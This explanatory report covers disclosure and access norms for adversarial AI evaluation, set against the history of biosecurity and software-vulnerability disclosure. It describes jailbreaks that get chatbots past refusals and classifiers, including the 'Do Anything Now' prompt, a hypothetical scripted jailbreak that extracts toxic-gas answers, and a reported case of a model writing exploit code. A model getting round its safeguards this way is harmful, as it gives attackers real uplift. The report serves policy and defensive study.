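# Dual-use research norms in adversarial AI evaluation: disclosure and access controls in practice

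## What adversarial evaluation produces and how it can do harm

Adversarial evaluation is the practice of testing an AI system by trying to make it do harm or give harmful help. Practitioners mostly call it red-teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" attacks its own side as an adversary would. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), as a structured search for flaws, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's cooperation. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports no consensus on what such tests should cover or how to grade them, and a worry that some of them are more for show than for reducing risk.

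Adversarial AI evaluation is dual-use research, which is done for a good purpose but produces results that could also help someone do harm. To find out whether a chatbot would help a poisoner, a tester has to try to get that help from it. If she succeeds, she has a file containing the help and a record of how she got it, and rules on disclosure and access are largely about such files.

### The testers and their targets

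Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that blocks harmful requests to the model or harmful answers from it. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for one or a few requests, while a universal one works across a wide range of them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the "Do Anything Now" prompt from the early days of ChatGPT as an example of a universal jailbreak. It worked on questions about hacking, weapons and prohibited sexual content.

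NIST separates evaluations of what a model can do from evaluations of whether its safeguards hold. To test capabilities, testers often use a misuse benchmark, a fixed set of tasks or questions that measures whether a model can or will help with harm. To test safeguards, they recruit skilled people to attack the model.

Developers do much of the adversarial evaluation themselves before a release. Government institutes also do it, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced systems. Some companies hire outsourcing firms to attack their systems, and *Organization Matters* (2025) includes interviews with staff at such firms. Academics and independent researchers make up the rest. The exercises catalogued in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming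 Instructions* (2026) had from fewer than 100 to more than 1,000 participants, ranging from crowdworkers to specialists in medicine or security.

People who run adversarial evaluations have different obligations to different parties. An employee has a contract and a manager to report to. An independent researcher with an ordinary account may have agreed only to the terms of service, so what happens to the results depends heavily on their own judgement.

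### One evaluation and what it leaves behind

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a company's chatbot would help someone make a toxic gas. Chemists write 200 questions, with correct answers and a marking scheme. The chatbot refuses nearly all of them. A colleague then finds a jailbreak and writes a short program that applies it to the whole list. The chatbot now answers 140 questions, and the chemists judge 30 of the answers correct and detailed enough to be of real help. In one session, the chatbot also finds a real security flaw in a stock-control program that many laboratories use.

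One product of adversarial evaluation is a set of test questions, which other developers could run on their own models to compare results. But an expert who asks about a particular step reveals that the step matters, and the answer key reveals far more. Nobody can recall the set once it is online. Publication also damages it as a test, since the text may end up in the training data of later models, an overlap that NIST advises evaluators to avoid. The UK AI Security Institute developed its chemistry and biology question sets privately, with over 280 questions in each, and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks.

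The company needs the exact jailbreak prompts to reproduce the problem and train its classifier against it, but an attacker could paste the same prompts into the chatbot without any skill. Once the team shares the prompts, it cannot take them back, although the company can make them less useful by blocking them. The attack program has a legitimate use in repeating the test after every attempted fix. It poses similar risks to the prompts but is worse in one respect, because it also works on questions the chemists never thought to ask.

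A few experts need the chatbot's answers to check the marking, and the company needs them to see what leaked, but hardly anyone else has a good use for them. The 30 good answers amount to part of a manual, and the marking makes them more dangerous than the raw output because the chemists have already separated the good answers from the bad. A draft scale for rating jailbreaks from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, lowers the rating where an attacker would need expertise to do that sorting. Repairing the chatbot later doesn't change what the answers say.

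Scores are the easiest product to publish. Customers and regulators can use them, and the main harm is that attackers can use a ranking to choose which model to try first. Logs are harder to publish because they contain everything above plus the failed attempts, which would save an attacker time. They also show that the team did what it claims and help the company distinguish its testers from real attackers. Since teams rarely publish full logs, they can still restrict or delete them.

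The makers of the stock-control program had no part in the test. They can repair the flaw if someone tells them about it, but until laboratories install the repair, anyone else who learns of the flaw can exploit it. Such a by-product is realistic. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a report in which Amazon researchers got one of Anthropic's models to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

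### Uplift is a difference

The harm that adversarial evaluation could do depends on uplift, which is how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with the model or the published result than with what is already available. If *p₁* is the chance of success with the model and *p₀* is the chance with search engines, textbooks and existing tools, uplift is *p₁ − p₀*. A frightening answer that anyone could find in a library has an uplift near zero.

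Measuring this requires a comparison group. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts using advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates also depends on how often the internet group succeeded. The same odds ratio would imply a success rate of about 34% with a model if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, and under 5% if 1% had.

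The uplift a jailbreak provides also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same result would provide zero uplift because every security scanner detects Log4Shell, and on the company's draft scale a zero for uplift ends the scoring.

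In cyber security, the baseline can shift within months. Much of the shift comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Help that only the best closed model could give in January may therefore be available from a downloadable model by August.

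Results can become more dangerous too. A jailbreak that extracts only poor answers from a weak chatbot may still work on a more capable successor. Publication also changes the baseline. If the university team posted its 30 answers, a chatbot that later repeated them would add nothing, so measured uplift would fall even though the public was less safe. The sensible baseline for a team deciding whether to publish is the world without its paper. *p₀* should also reflect existing obstacles, such as controls on the necessary materials. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) asks analysts to set out the existing risk and defences before they claim that a model adds to either, and NIST likewise confines its guidance to this added, or marginal, risk.

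### Whom to tell, what to publish, whom to let in

The team has to decide whom to tell first: the chatbot company, the makers of the stock-control program, or perhaps a government institute. Computer security has a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells those who can fix it, then publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming has not adopted this custom with the same commitment, and relays complaints about unclear reporting procedures and distrust between testers and the companies they test.

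An evaluation team also has to decide what to publish, and it has options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. It could release the scores but withhold the questions, or describe a technique without printing a prompt. CNAS makes this second distinction in its proposal for rating jailbreaks. The choice affects how dangerous a finding is. On Anthropic's draft scale, a jailbreak that was hard to find and that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero for discoverability, while a public one gets the full score. Biologists faced the same problem earlier and developed forms of review before publication.

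Finally, the team must decide who gets access to whatever it holds back. Another laboratory may need the questions to check the result, and a reviewer may need to see some of the answers. Developers must make a similar decision about their models, because testers learn more from a version with fewer safeguards. NIST suggests that developers consider offering such a version to vetted researchers. Anthropic offers a form of verified access, in which some users can work without its classifiers' restrictions after a manual check of their organisation's legitimacy, compliance with company policy and information security.

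### The case for openness and the case for restriction

Openness lets other people repeat a test, which they need to do before they rely on it. If the university team announces 30 dangerous answers but shows no evidence, the company can deny the claim and nobody outside can tell who is right. Openness also gets flaws fixed. Anthropic cites the security community's long-standing view, shared by the US government, that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. Secrecy works only against attackers who have not found the flaw themselves. Some attackers are looking, and Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. Publication also lets rival developers check their own models and lets researchers without industry connections work on defences.

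The argument for disclosure is also political. Companies that test their own products have an obvious interest in results that attract little attention, while legislators and customers have to act on what they are told. The UK government (2025) cited transparency and public trust among its reasons for releasing its institute's findings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes broad professional support for public, third-party red-teaming but few attempts to put it into practice. Material can also stay secret after the reasons for secrecy no longer apply, since the people who hold it may have little incentive to revisit the decision.

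The first argument for restriction is that a team can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. When nobody knows how harmful a result is, this favours waiting, even if most results later prove harmless. Restriction also need not shut out serious researchers, because they can apply for access. The extra readers gained by full publication are then disproportionately people who would not apply or would fail the check, and any one of them could be enough to cause a disaster.

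The benefits of disclosing software flaws do not automatically carry over to AI evaluation. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders because it leads to a repair, but there is no repair for correct instructions for making a poison. The need for replication adds to the problem, because the details that let a colleague repeat the work may also let a criminal use it. NIST asks evaluators to document their methods in enough detail to reproduce them, and asks developers to publish only what does not endanger public safety. For the most hazardous parts of an evaluation, meeting both requests requires keeping some of the documentation private.

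A good deal therefore hangs on whether a fix exists, and on how quickly it arrives.

### Why a jailbreak is harder to fix than a bug

A programmer who learns of an ordinary software bug can usually find the faulty lines, change them and check that the attack now fails. A chatbot's refusals can't be fixed this way because they come from training on examples, which gives the model only an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. CNAS notes that better data makes this boundary more precise but never perfect. Anthropic says that full robustness to jailbreaks is "probably impossible" for any model and that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch.

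In response to the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Anthropic says the output that still gets through is too limited to help an attacker. When such output is useful, repeated attempts can make even a low success rate a problem. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the developer notices and closes the account.

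Safeguards do improve. The UK AI Security Institute measured a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, but it also found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. On this evidence, developers can realistically only make attacks take more time and effort.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models, which is why CNAS wants a standing government process to test each newly reported jailbreak on models across the industry. When ordinary software products share a flaw through a common component, the component's maintainers can write one fix for everyone, but each AI developer has to train and test its own defence. If the university team tells only the company whose model it tested, and publishes as soon as that company is ready, it may expose the users of every other affected model.

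A developer cannot patch every copy of an open-weight model after release. NIST warns that once a model's parameters are widely available, there are severely limited options for withdrawing it or preventing further sharing and modification. The developer can strengthen the next release, and hosting sites can take down the old one, but neither step changes the copies that people have already downloaded.

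## 1975 to 2018: the rules that biology and computer security had worked out

Biologists and computer security researchers had each argued for decades about how to handle dangerous findings before anyone needed rules for jailbreaks. Biologists came to review risky work before it starts and occasionally to keep results back for good, while security researchers came to report flaws privately and publish them by a deadline.

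### From Asilomar to the Fink report

In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another. Some worried that a modified bacterium might escape and spread disease, and in July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Nobody could enforce the request, but researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the experiments.

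Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA agreed to match containment to estimated hazard. Low-risk experiments could go ahead with ordinary precautions, while riskier ones needed specially built laboratories and host bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into guidelines for the work it funded. The guidelines were still in force in August 2026, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards.

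Asilomar dealt with accidents, and its organisers kept deliberate misuse off the agenda. Containment would have done little to prevent misuse, because keeping materials inside a laboratory does not stop others from using a published method. Misuse became harder to ignore in 2001, when Australian researchers working on a contraceptive for mice reported that they had unexpectedly made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. That autumn, someone posted anthrax spores to US politicians and journalists. The US National Academies asked a committee under Gerald Fink, a geneticist at MIT, how to handle biological research that others could use to cause harm.

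The Fink report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), listed seven "experiments of concern" that experts should review before the work began, including making a vaccine ineffective and making a pathogen spread more easily. The committee also wanted a national advisory board, but it left decisions about publication to scientists and journal editors. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026) recognises most of the list in the US policy of July 2026. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes much of the research in question, calls the Fink report excellent but neglected.

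### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. Both teams had NIH funding. They argued that health officials who knew which mutations mattered could watch for them in wild viruses. In August Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

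US officials referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the government had created on the Fink committee's advice. In December the board recommended publishing the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to consider the cuts if the government found a way to get the full papers to scientists with a legitimate need for them.

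The heads of NIH defended the research in a newspaper article that month. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that funded it, later argued that a pandemic was more likely to arise in nature than from such work. In *The Fauci factor*, Wain-Hobson (2026) objects that nobody had weighed the risks against the benefits beforehand, and that officials commissioned a formal assessment only after the controversy had begun. He is a partisan in this dispute, but his point about timing is a good one, since the experiments were finished and Fouchier had already described his at a conference in Malta.

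Officials never found a way to share the details selectively, partly for legal reasons. US export controls exempt basic research that its authors are free to publish, so details removed from a paper could lose the exemption and require a licence before anyone sent them to a colleague abroad. A footnote in the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012) warns of this. Freedom-of-information law raised the opposite worry, that officials holding the details might have to release them.

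It was also unclear who should receive the secret details. Flu surveillance depends on laboratories in dozens of countries, and details shared with all of them might not have stayed secret. Countries that supplied virus samples expected to see the results. Fouchier's starting virus came from Indonesia, which had once stopped sharing samples because it felt it got too little in return. Nobody could settle who would decide which applicants qualified. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened 22 people, mostly flu researchers and public health officials, who preferred full publication after a delay.

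On March 30 the advisory board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The revised papers made clear that ferrets which caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it, and the members had heard new evidence that the findings would help surveillance. There was also no way to share the details selectively, so the compromise the board had chosen in December was no longer possible. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the answer they wanted.

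The papers appeared in May and June 2012, eight to ten months after submission, with their methods intact. The episode had a larger effect on later research than on the papers themselves. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* traces US oversight of enhanced pandemic pathogens to these publications.

### A toxin sequence kept back

Redaction did happen in 2013, in a case that interested far fewer readers. Stephen Arnon's team at the California Department of Public Health had found what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin in a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known, and the team reported that none of the available antitoxins worked against this one. After consulting federal agencies, the researchers described the toxin in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* but withheld its genetic sequence until someone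 developed a treatment.

The alarm was exaggerated. Scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration published the strain's genome in late 2014, and in 2015 Susan Maslanka and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that existing type A antitoxin neutralised it. The Californian team had good reason to be careful, given what it believed in 2013. But other laboratories needed the sequence or the strain to find the mistake, so the redaction made it harder to test the claim used to justify it.

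### How US review of dual-use biology works

The 2012 policy, issued the day before the board's second vote, moved the main decision earlier. It defines dual-use research of concern as life-science research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that others could directly misapply, with serious and broad consequences. Funding agencies identify such research as follows.

1. It checks whether the project involves any of 15 listed agents and toxins, among them Ebola virus, botulinum toxin and highly pathogenic bird flu.
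2. It checks whether the project is likely to have any of seven listed effects, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which species it infects.
3. If the project matches both lists, officials judge whether it meets the definition.
4. If it does, they weigh the risks and benefits, including the risk of open access to the results, and agree a risk mitigation plan with the researcher or institution.

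Fouchier's project would have matched the bird flu entry on one list and the entries for transmissibility and host range on the other. A plan to reduce the risk can change the experiment, add security, or set where, when and in how much detail the researchers report it. If the plan isn't enough, the agency can ask for voluntary redaction, classify the research or refuse funding. The agency can't require redaction, because a 1985 presidential directive makes classification the means of keeping federally funded basic research secret.

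In 2014 a companion policy made universities and institutes responsible for the first review. The lead researcher flags a project, a committee at the institution decides whether it is of concern and drafts the plan, and the funder approves the plan. The government also paused funding that year for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It ended the pause in 2017 when it introduced a separate framework, under which a panel at the US health department reviews work likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens. According to the libertarian magazine Reason (2025), the panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* describes overlapping rules, some binding and some advisory, many of them limited to certain agents or to federal money.

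The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) combined the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Category 1 kept the test of a listed agent plus a listed outcome, and the funder made the final decision, as Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* explains. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Only voluntary guidance covered purely computational work. Institutions had a year to prepare, until May 6, 2025.

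On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) gave officials 120 days to write it and required them to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The order's list of dangerous outcomes closely follows the seven effects listed in 2012. In June, NIH (2025) began terminating some projects abroad and suspending others. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied biosafety practitioners' views of the 2024 policy, say the government introduced it and then quickly rescinded it.

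The replacement arrived more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of agents. It prohibits federal funding for research on any biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and that could seriously harm society. Research with only the potential for such an outcome can still get money, but it has to pass through several hands:

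- The lead researcher attests in writing whether the proposal falls into either class. If it may, the researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution prepare an initial risk-benefit analysis before applying.
- If the funder is interested, they write a full assessment and a risk mitigation plan.
- A single national review body then advises the funder, normally within 90 days, on whether the work avoids the prohibited class.
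- Once the work is under way, the institution's committee checks it at least annually. A researcher whose project may have crossed into the prohibited class must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours.

The national body may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that a project raises no concern. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The plan's purpose has also changed since 2012, when it was meant to let risky research continue with safeguards. It must now ensure that prohibited research does not happen.

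By contrast, the provisions on publication are mild. A plan may require researchers to alert a journal before they submit, and the government suggests that editors consider stricter review than usual. The prohibition does not cover purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern, but the White House is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI. Institutions without federal money are only encouraged to follow equivalent procedures. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take further legislation.

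Much of this system did not yet exist in late 2026. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects on hold until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. The body was due by October 18 and the guidance to institutions by November 17, but there was no public sign of either by late November.

Officials and outside experts disagree about the policy's merits. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that specialists fear it will weaken preparation for outbreaks. In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), ASPR, the federal preparedness office, praises a "single, clear standard". But RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective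 criteria for the prohibited class, which suggests that the standard is not yet clear. Dropping the agent list allows the policy to cover organisms that nobody thought to list, but it leaves more to judgement.

### CERT/CC and the quarrel over full disclosure

On November 2, 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of those connected. Administrators had no central place to report the problem or get a remedy. Within weeks DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded computer security's first coordinating body, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Its staff received reports of flaws, worked out which companies' products had them, sent those companies the details and published advisories.

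Many researchers came to distrust this arrangement. CERT/CC at first set no deadline, so a company could delay acting on a report while the finder kept quiet and customers stayed exposed. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people posted full details of flaws, often with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, argued that criminals were trading flaws anyway and that users could take precautions only against problems they knew about. They also thought some vendors would fix flaws only if publicly embarrassed.

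Vendors replied that published attack code let people carry out attacks they could never have written themselves. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, made this case in 2001 in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*. His examples were worms, self-spreading programs like Morris's, that had exploited published flaws. Patches for those flaws existed before the worms struck, but many users had not installed them, so releasing a fix was not enough to protect them.

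The compromise was a deadline, which lets the finder of a flaw keep quiet for a while without letting the vendor control how long. In October 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it allowed for earlier or later publication in exceptional cases. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software, adopted a 90-day deadline when it started in 2014.

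The threat to publish a flaw works only if the finder sometimes carries it out. Google's Project Zero reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on October 13, 2014, and published it 90 days later, on January 11, 2015. Microsoft had asked Google to wait for its scheduled patch on January 13 and complained publicly that publishing two days early would hurt customers. Google kept the 90-day deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors with a patch already scheduled.

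### Heartbleed, day by day

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, let attackers read passwords and secret keys from a server's memory. A large share of websites used OpenSSL, which a small, mostly volunteer team maintained. The *Sydney Morning Herald* reconstructed the sequence of events in April 2014.

- March 21: Google, where Neel Mehta had found the flaw, had a repair ready and began applying it to its own servers.
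- March 31: By this date Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had received a tip and repaired its systems.
- April 1: Google told the OpenSSL team. The maintainers later settled on April 9 for the public release.
- April 3: Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm, had found the same flaw independently and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre.
- April 4: Akamai, another large carrier of web traffic, patched its servers.
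- April 6: Red Hat, which distributes the Linux operating system, offered details to other distributors under an embargo ending on April 9.
- April 7: The Finnish report reached OpenSSL. The maintainers reasoned that a second discovery made a leak or an attack more likely, and they published the flaw and the repair that day.

For up to 17 days, some of the best-resourced companies were safe while most people on the internet were exposed without knowing it. Wider advance notice would have protected more users, but each additional recipient would have increased the risk of a leak.

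Zakir Durumeric and colleagues measured what followed in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). They estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular websites with encrypted connections had been vulnerable. They found no evidence of attacks in the network records they checked from before public disclosure, but the first of almost 700 sources was trying to exploit the flaw within 24 hours of it. The announcement had alerted attackers as well as defenders. Weeks later, the researchers emailed a randomly chosen group of operators whose servers were still vulnerable. About 40% of that group patched within eight days, compared with 27% of a group they had not yet contacted.

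### Standards, bounties and severity scores

By the mid-2010s, companies could follow written standards for handling vulnerability reports. ISO/IEC 29147, first published in 2014, describes how a vendor should receive reports from outsiders and publish advisories. Its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, published in 2013, covers how the vendor should confirm a report internally, then develop and release a fix. Neither standard sets a common deadline. In practice, they mainly help by giving people who find flaws an address to write to and some idea of what will happen next.

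Bug bounties gave people who found security flaws a financial reason to report them. Netscape offered rewards for flaws in a test version of its browser in 1995, and after 2010 Google, Facebook and Microsoft ran large programmes. Companies such as HackerOne began to manage programmes for others. A company typically publishes rules of conduct, a range of payments and a list of the systems that people may test, and pays the first person to report a valid flaw. AI developers later adapted bug bounties to cover jailbreaks.

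Bounties can be good value. Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner compared two programmes in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013). Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in its Chrome browser and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 in Firefox. These accounted for 28% and 24% of the flaws listed in the browsers' security advisories. Each programme cost roughly as much as employing one security researcher, who would have been unlikely to find as many. But bounties often require confidentiality, so a company can also use them to buy silence about a flaw it is slow to fix.

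A company with hundreds of reports also has to decide which to repair first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which dates from 2005, rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score for a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component has two parts:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated 0, 0.22 or 0.56. The other four letters stand for how remotely someone can attack, how complex the attack is, what privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. The score is the sum, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact is zero, the score is zero, much as zero uplift ends the scoring on Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks.

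Heartbleed exposed secrets but did not alter data or stop the service, so C is 0.56 and I and A are 0, which gives an impact score of 3.6. Anyone on the internet could exploit it easily, without an account or a user's help, which gives an exploitability score of 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.9. The total rounds up to 7.5, which is rated "high". The flaw scored 5.0, or "medium", under version 2 of the system, which was in use when it became public.

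The difference comes mainly from how the two versions define their categories. Version 2 rated Heartbleed's loss of confidentiality as "partial", whereas version 3 rates it as "high" because the exposed data could include a secret key. Experts chose both the categories and their weights by judgement. CVSS also describes how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci compared scores with records of real attacks and concluded that choosing what to patch by a high CVSS score alone was no better than choosing at random. Whether an exploit was on sale in criminal markets was much more informative.

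### Do deadlines speed up patches?

A software vendor pays to develop a patch, but its customers bear most of the damage from a delay. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu modelled a vendor choosing when to release a patch and a public body choosing when to publish the flaw. In their model, the vendor typically releases the patch later than would be best for society, and the public body can reduce the harm by giving the vendor less time before publication. It usually should not publish the flaw immediately, because users would then face attacks with no patch to install.

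The best-known measurement comes from Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Telang and Yubao Yang, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq, to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet patched a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to do so if the flaw was public. For example, if vendors had a 1% chance each day of patching a secret flaw, half of such flaws would be patched after 69 days. If the flaws were public and the daily chance rose to 2.5%, half would be patched after 27 days.

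The study measured the effect of actual publication, not the threat of publication that a deadline creates. Early publication also isn't random, since a flaw may leak because many people are interested in it, and that interest could also hurry the vendor. The study adjusted for severity and other differences, but it could not assign disclosure at random.

Project Zero's figures bear more directly on deadlines. In February 2015 Google reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the team's first 154 resolved bugs within 90 days, and 95% of those filed and fixed since October 2014. Of the 376 bugs reported under the standard deadline from 2019 to 2021, vendors had fixed 93%. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days to 52 over roughly the same period. There was no comparison group, and vendors may respond faster to Google than to a student, but few seem unable to meet a 90-day deadline.

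Releasing a patch faster doesn't necessarily reduce harm. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. Before disclosure, the attacks lasted 312 days on average and mostly hit few targets. Afterward, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. In *The Attack of the Clones* (2015), Antonio Nappa and colleagues found that users were slow to install patches. They followed 1,593 flaws in ten common programs, and when attack code appeared, the median share of vulnerable computers with the patch was at most 14%.

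The case for publishing also depends on how long a flaw would otherwise have stayed secret. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), found that 15% to 20% of flaws in a set of over 4,300, mostly in browsers and phones, had a second independent discoverer within a year. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 unpublished flaws in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) and put the annual rate at 5.7%. The rates may differ because many researchers hunt for flaws in browsers, while a private collection consists of flaws that had escaped notice. If the higher rate is right, waiting for a slow vendor is dangerous, which makes publishing a flaw without a patch easier to defend than it would be at 5.7%.

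### What each field assumes about a fix

Security researchers assume that someone can fix a vulnerability and that users can install the fix. Secrecy is useful only while that work is going on, so it has an end date. Biologists cannot assume this, because a vaccine or antitoxin may take years to develop and may never reach everyone who needs it. A dangerous biological method may be just as dangerous after 90 days, so a deadline for publishing it would make little sense.

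Unusual cases in each field support this explanation. The Californian botulinum team expected an antitoxin and tied publication to it, an arrangement close to an embargo. In computer security, people have accepted long delays before disclosure when repairs were difficult. Fixing the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which affected most modern computers, required changes from chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies. Project Zero reported the flaws in June 2017, and the details stayed private until January 2018, more than twice the normal 90 days.

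Flavio Garcia and two colleagues found weaknesses in a chip in car keys that many manufacturers used to stop thieves from starting cars. They told the chip's maker months before they planned to publish, but owners could not fix cars already on the road by downloading an update. In 2013 Volkswagen obtained an injunction against publication from the High Court in London. The paper came out in 2015 with one sentence removed.

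Practical constraints also affect when review can happen. A virologist needs a grant and a specialised laboratory, so the US government can ask questions before funding the work. But a bug hunter needs only a computer and often does not know what she will find, so no committee could have reviewed Heartbleed in advance. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues looked to both fields for lessons for AI companies, while calling the fields' norms "still imperfect and limited". A company can review a planned evaluation as a funder reviews an experiment, but an independent tester with an ordinary chatbot account is in much the same position as the bug hunter.

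## 2019 to 2022: the first decisions to withhold in AI

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full. GPT-2 wrote text by predicting one word after another, and its paragraphs could pass for human writing. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. AI researchers commonly published their models along with their papers, so the decision started an argument that lasted most of the year.

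OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) presents the decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure in computer security. The comparison was loose because GPT-2's ability to write convincing text was its purpose, not a flaw that anyone could repair. OpenAI wanted to give other people time to prepare, and it admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right.

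### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first released a small version of GPT-2, then three larger ones over the next nine months, a method it called staged release. The larger versions had more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and wrote more coherently.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Released alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
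| August 20 | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

From May, OpenAI also shared the larger versions privately with selected partners, an early form of controlled access. Four universities and institutes studied them between release stages.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, working with Cornell University, tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In one group, 72% judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said in August 2019 that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

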